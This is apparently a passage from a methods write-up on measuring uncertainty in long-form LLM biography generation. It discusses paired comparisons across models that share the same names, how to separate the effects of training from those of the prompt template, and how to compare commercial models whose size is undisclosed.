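Using the same names for both models gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their error rates, because an obscure person is usually hard for both. Suppose each model's error rate has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across biographies, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.6. With 183 shared names, the margin of error for the difference is about 3 points, compared with about 5 if each model had a separate set of 183 names.

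Measuring a difference between models precisely does not identify its cause. A researcher can study the effect of later training by comparing several tuned versions of one base model, as with Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu 3. Studying the effect of the template requires keeping the model the same while changing the prompt format.

### Commercial models

Researchers cannot match most commercial models by size, because the developers do not publish parameter counts. GPT-5.2 had by far the lowest AURC on biographies, but outsiders cannot tell how much of its lead comes from size. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* uses larger markers for larger models in its figures, and assumes that models of undisclosed size are large.

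A comparison that includes commercial systems may have to use stated confidence or repeated sampling for every model, even if another score works better for the open ones. An operator choosing between commercial models can match them by price or response time rather than size to find the more reliable one, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from those of training and design.
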